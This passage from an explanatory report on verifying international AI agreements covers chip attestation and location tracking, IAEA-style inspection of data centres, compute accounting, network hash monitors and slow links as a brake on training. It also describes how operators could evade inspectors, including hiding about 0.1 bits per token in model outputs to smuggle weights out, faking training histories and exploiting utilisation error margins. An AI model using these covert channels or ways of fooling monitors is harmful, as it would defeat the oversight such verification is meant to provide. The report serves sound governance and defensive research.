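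This is a good argument against a secret or universal shutdown function, but a weaker one against attestation, which NVIDIA sells as a way to make GPUs more trustworthy. A read-only location check also gives an attacker less to exploit than a licence that can stop the chip, though the network connection and the record of chip locations still need protection. NVIDIA has long distinguished hardware controls from optional, user-managed software. Its new requirement makes that distinction less clear, because some customers must now accept the software to get the chips.

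Eastland reports that an industry group that includes NVIDIA had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA's own use of Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that chip tracking is infeasible in general, but it does not show that the software would detect a determined smuggler.

China has the opposite concern from American lawmakers. In 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. The regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied it, but this is hard for an outsider to verify because an advanced chip contains billions of transistors and its design is a trade secret.

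For both sides to accept a verification function, the buyer's government would therefore need evidence that the function does nothing else. Publishing the firmware would help, as would letting foreign specialists examine the design and test randomly chosen chips. A joint committee like the one at J-MOX could carry out these reviews, but they would be more difficult for chip companies because competitors could profit from what the reviewers learned.

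### Chips already sold

A new chip rule cannot add a secret key or a sealed enclosure to a chip already in use. Firmware can sometimes make better use of a chip's existing features, but this depends on the chip model. The Fleet Intelligence service can monitor NVIDIA's Hopper chips, including the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Since developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, the lack of attestation for Hopper may be a limit of the service rather than the hardware.

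Many smuggled chips are older models. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs along Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. They included the H100 and the still older A100, which Fleet Intelligence does not support. For these chips, physical inventories may be the only dependable check. The June amendment would cover older chips if someone re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country, but a smuggler would not report the transfer.

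Rapid replacement reduces this problem much faster than it could at a reactor. Suppose total AI computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip has the required features. After three years, the older chips would provide only an eighth of the capacity, even if all of them were still in use. But they could still do as much computation as before, so a government could not ignore a large stockpile of them.

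Fast turnover also leaves regulators little time to influence each design. NVIDIA has introduced a new generation of data centre chips about every two years. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, that requirement might not apply until the end of 2030, after two more generations had gone on sale.

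The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States. The nuclear-weapon States have a similar exemption from most IAEA inspections, but other States accepted it in a treaty, which countries that import AI chips have not done. If governments later want a treaty on AI training, they would need to verify American data centres too, so there is a case for putting the same features in chips for the domestic market.

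## Data centres built to be inspected and protected

A government that does not trust the chips in a foreign data centre could check them using equipment installed elsewhere in the building. A data centre houses servers and their power supply, cooling and network, and the largest contain hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Two governments that agree to limit AI training would each want to check the other's data centres without revealing their own companies' model weights or customer data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework the IAEA uses. Inspectors would need to confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that this work follows the rules, that the site did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is missing from the declarations. The framework covers only work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips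 running for several months, so it would not apply to small users. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also starts from the IAEA's tools and examines them one at a time.

### Floor plans, racks and cameras

The operator would begin by declaring the floor plan and the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, to find hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. To confirm the inventory, they could trace a random sample of chips from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction.

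Cameras could show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would need tamper-evident ones that they can check themselves, like the ones they use at nuclear plants.

Seals would be less useful in a data centre than in a spent fuel store, because chips often fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes roughly one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is about five failures a day. If technicians had to open a sealed rack for each repair, inspectors would have to replace about 150 seals a month. The operator could instead leave failed chips in place until a monthly visit. By then about 1.5% of the chips would be out of use, or more if one failure disables a whole server.

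### Accounting for computation

An inventory does not show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore propose comparing the site's total computation with the declared work that inspectors have verified:

unaccounted computation = estimated total − verified declared work

This resembles MUF at a nuclear plant. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed, which engineers call their utilisation. Over 30 days they perform:

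10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the chips' time, the operator could have done about 5 × 10²³ undeclared operations a month. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the example in the previous section, would take about 16 years. At a site with a million chips, the operator could complete the run in two months using the same 5%. As with plutonium at a reprocessing plant, a given percentage error leaves more unaccounted for at a larger site.

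Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate how much computation took place.

| What inspectors measure | How they use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each chip was active | compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken | estimating the best achievable utilisation |
| Power use | multiply the energy by the operations per unit of energy | efficiency varies with the work, the chip and the temperature |
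| Pattern of power use or data traffic | check that it fits the declared work | the operator might produce the same pattern in less time |

Small errors in the assumed utilisation have large effects. If inspectors assume that the declared work runs at 40%, but the operator's engineers have secretly reached 45%, the operator could finish that work in under 27 days and use the remaining time for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, and the accounts would still balance. If inspectors assume 45% and an honest operator achieves only 40%, 11% of the chip-hours will appear to be missing. Repeating the check every month does not help, because the error is in the same direction each time, like the error from a miscalibrated tank at Rokkasho.

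Power readings are also uncertain. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model, for example, the chips' computing output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A few ordinary meters could cover a whole site, but their readings would include the cooling system and other equipment. A meter on the supply to each server would be more precise, but measuring individual chips might require a new server design.

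An operator could also pad its declarations by listing the same job twice or including calculations it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect useless steps hidden in a program to be harder to find.

### Where the comparison with MUF fails

An inventory can reveal that a State has removed 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, but it cannot reveal the theft of a model by copying, because the original stays in place. One undetected training run could also supply any number of data centres with the finished model, whereas a State that diverts one significant quantity of plutonium has to divert another to get more.

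The same chips can forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips computed as well as how much. They face a similar problem at a reactor that could irradiate undeclared uranium, but that misuse produces plutonium, which they might find later.

Governments would also struggle to set a lasting equivalent of the significant quantity. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so an amount of unaccounted-for computing that is harmless today might be enough to train a dangerous model in a few years. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

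### Recording what crosses the network

Inspectors can monitor the traffic between chips, which reveals more about the computation, or the traffic between the site and the outside world, which passes through far fewer cables.

Baker and colleagues estimate the traffic between servers at around 100 GB a second. A monitor that recorded all of it would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Links between individual chips are about ten times as fast, and monitoring them would require changes to proprietary hardware. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such records that the chips ran only the declared work.

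Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on a data centre's external links that calculates hashes of the data entering and leaving. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. If inspectors later challenge a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Inspectors need to challenge only a sample. With 3,200 random challenges, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

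Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplies. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check the device's work. The device also removes places where the operator could hide a message. It overwrites spare fields in the data packets, some with random numbers that both sides generate together, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.

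The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. When inspectors rerun a model, they have to tolerate small numerical differences, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel carries:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits, so an operator could leak it from the site in a little over two days. This assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. Software that produces exactly the same result each time would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model. An operator that faked hardware failures to send messages could leak only about a thousand bits a day.

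The device makes it hard to remove the results of undeclared work, but it does not prevent the work. An operator that needed only a yes-or-no answer from a secret computation could still get it out. The design also depends on data having no other way out of the building, so inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical external link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that higher rate, so speed does not look like a fundamental obstacle, but nobody has tested the complete system.

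### A room that neither side controls alone

Inspectors can test the operator's declarations by repeating the part of a training run between two saved snapshots, as in Shavit's proposal, or by rerunning a sample of customers' requests. They must do this without seeing the weights or the requests, so they need computers that both sides trust.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement with an inner and an outer room. The inspectors supply and run the computers in the inner room. The operator's side controls the outer room, where its guards search people as they leave and metal screening blocks radio signals. The inspectors take away only a short result, such as pass or fail.

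An operator could still invent a training history that passes a rerun. It might submit "training" code that merely copies in weights it had calculated earlier, or join records from different runs. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data. They can also test whether each snapshot has memorised the data the model had just seen, as a real one should. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences.

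The inspectors' choice of chips is difficult too. If they use the same type as the operator, they may bring in any hidden functions the manufacturer built into it. If they use another type, their results will differ slightly from the operator's. They could simulate the operator's chips in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chips themselves.

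Some of this work has commercial uses. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that lets customers check whether an AI provider trained or ran a model as promised. It divides the computation into blocks that secure processors can rerun separately, so customers can check faster by using more processors.

An outside evaluator has a much easier task if the company provides a model for testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which security features in the hardware kept the evaluation confidential. An evaluation like this requires no change to the building, but it cannot show whether the company has secretly trained another model. To establish that, an auditor would also need the chip inventory, the meters and the network records.

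### Links too slow for training

The parties could make large-scale training impractical on chips reserved for other work, instead of analysing every job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to limit the speed of links between chips so they could distinguish permitted use of finished models from prohibited training. If the treaty's technical body decided no available method was good enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

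Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has a trillion parameters, and training it takes 100,000 steps. Several groups of chips train it together, and at each step they exchange an update of 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 TB. Over a link of 100 billion bits a second, each exchange takes 160 seconds, so the exchanges alone take about six months. Over a link of 1 billion bits a second, they take about 50 years.

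Answering customers' requests needs much less capacity. If a group of chips produces 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group sends only 160 million bits a second, so the slower link is fast enough.

Like the fixed sets of chips in the previous section, slow links lose their effect if developers learn to exchange less data. If developers cut the data a hundredfold, the exchanges over the slower link would again take only six months. Inspectors could then lower the limit by a factor of about six before it interfered with the permitted work. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is right, slow links would delay undeclared training but could not be the only safeguard against it.

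A more ambitious scheme would require several parties to approve each training run cryptographically before it could start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of such a scheme. Designers would still have to decide what happens if a party does not respond.

### Protecting a site that admits inspectors

Model weights are much easier to steal than nuclear material. A thief can carry a terabyte of weights in a pocket or send them through a cable, so walls and guards do little unless designers also control the network.

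One way to do this is to send all outside traffic through a few links with low outgoing capacity. A 1 TB model would take about 93 days to leave through a link limited to a million bits a second. Inspectors would also have fewer links to monitor. But a site that serves customers could not work under such a limit. At the same 200 bytes per token, the 200,000 chips in the earlier example would send about 640 billion bits a second. Designers could therefore put training in a separate building with a strict limit, and the operator could declare each transfer of a finished model.

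Operators also encrypt data to protect it from thieves, but encryption hides it from the inspectors' monitors too. Cankaya and colleagues would put their device at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the device would record the encrypted data, and the operator would give the keys to the secure checking facility after each session. This reduces the conflict between security and inspection, but the operator has to store old keys and data that a thief would want.

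The monitoring equipment could itself be used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators take apart a random sample of the devices, keep the rest disconnected from the internet, and accompany inspectors when they read the records on site. Designers could put meters and network monitors in a room with its own entrance, so that inspectors would enter the chip halls only to check the inventory or investigate a problem.

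Admitting inspectors is harder at military sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips beside secret military equipment, because inspectors might then need access to both. They also suggest researching data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could check and seal a container before the military moved it to an undisclosed place, though somebody would still have to monitor it there.

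Inspectors could also learn a lot from employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors control a building near the operator's offices and regularly interview staff there in private. If many employees go and all visits last the same length of time, the operator cannot easily tell who reported a violation. The arrangement needs no new technology, so governments could set it up quickly, but it might fail if only a few loyal people knew about the violation.

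### Whether current sites could be adapted

The main arguments for retrofitting are speed and cost. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. They expect a full system for verifying rules on data centres to take a few years. New functions inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity. Replacing 4 million chips early, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

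External devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could build them together or examine them closely. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without making States or companies reveal their secrets. Operators could fit meters and external network monitors to existing buildings without replacing the chips.

Retrofitting may not provide enough assurance. Close monitoring could require a device for every chip, or millions of devices worldwide, and the most informative network monitors need redesigned hardware. Inspectors who first see a building after it is finished have also missed the chance to look behind its walls during construction. Baker and colleagues expect external monitoring to work best while governments can tolerate some undeclared computation, and they warn that operators could probably circumvent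 the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

The time estimates are also uncertain, because they are forecasts for systems nobody has built. Nuclear projects have taken much longer than planned, even with far more experience to draw on. Research funding for AI verification has also been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for flexHEG, the sealed supervisor described in the previous section, and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

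Retrofitting therefore looks feasible for an agreement that only requires governments to declare their chips and account for most of their use. It is much less convincing for a ban on training runs that would need only a small share of a very large site. For new sites, designers could provide space for a meter at each server, a few well-defined network exits, spare cable routes and a room for rerunning work. As at J-MOX, it would make sense to settle the spaces and connections early and buy the electronics late, because nobody yet knows which devices both sides would accept.
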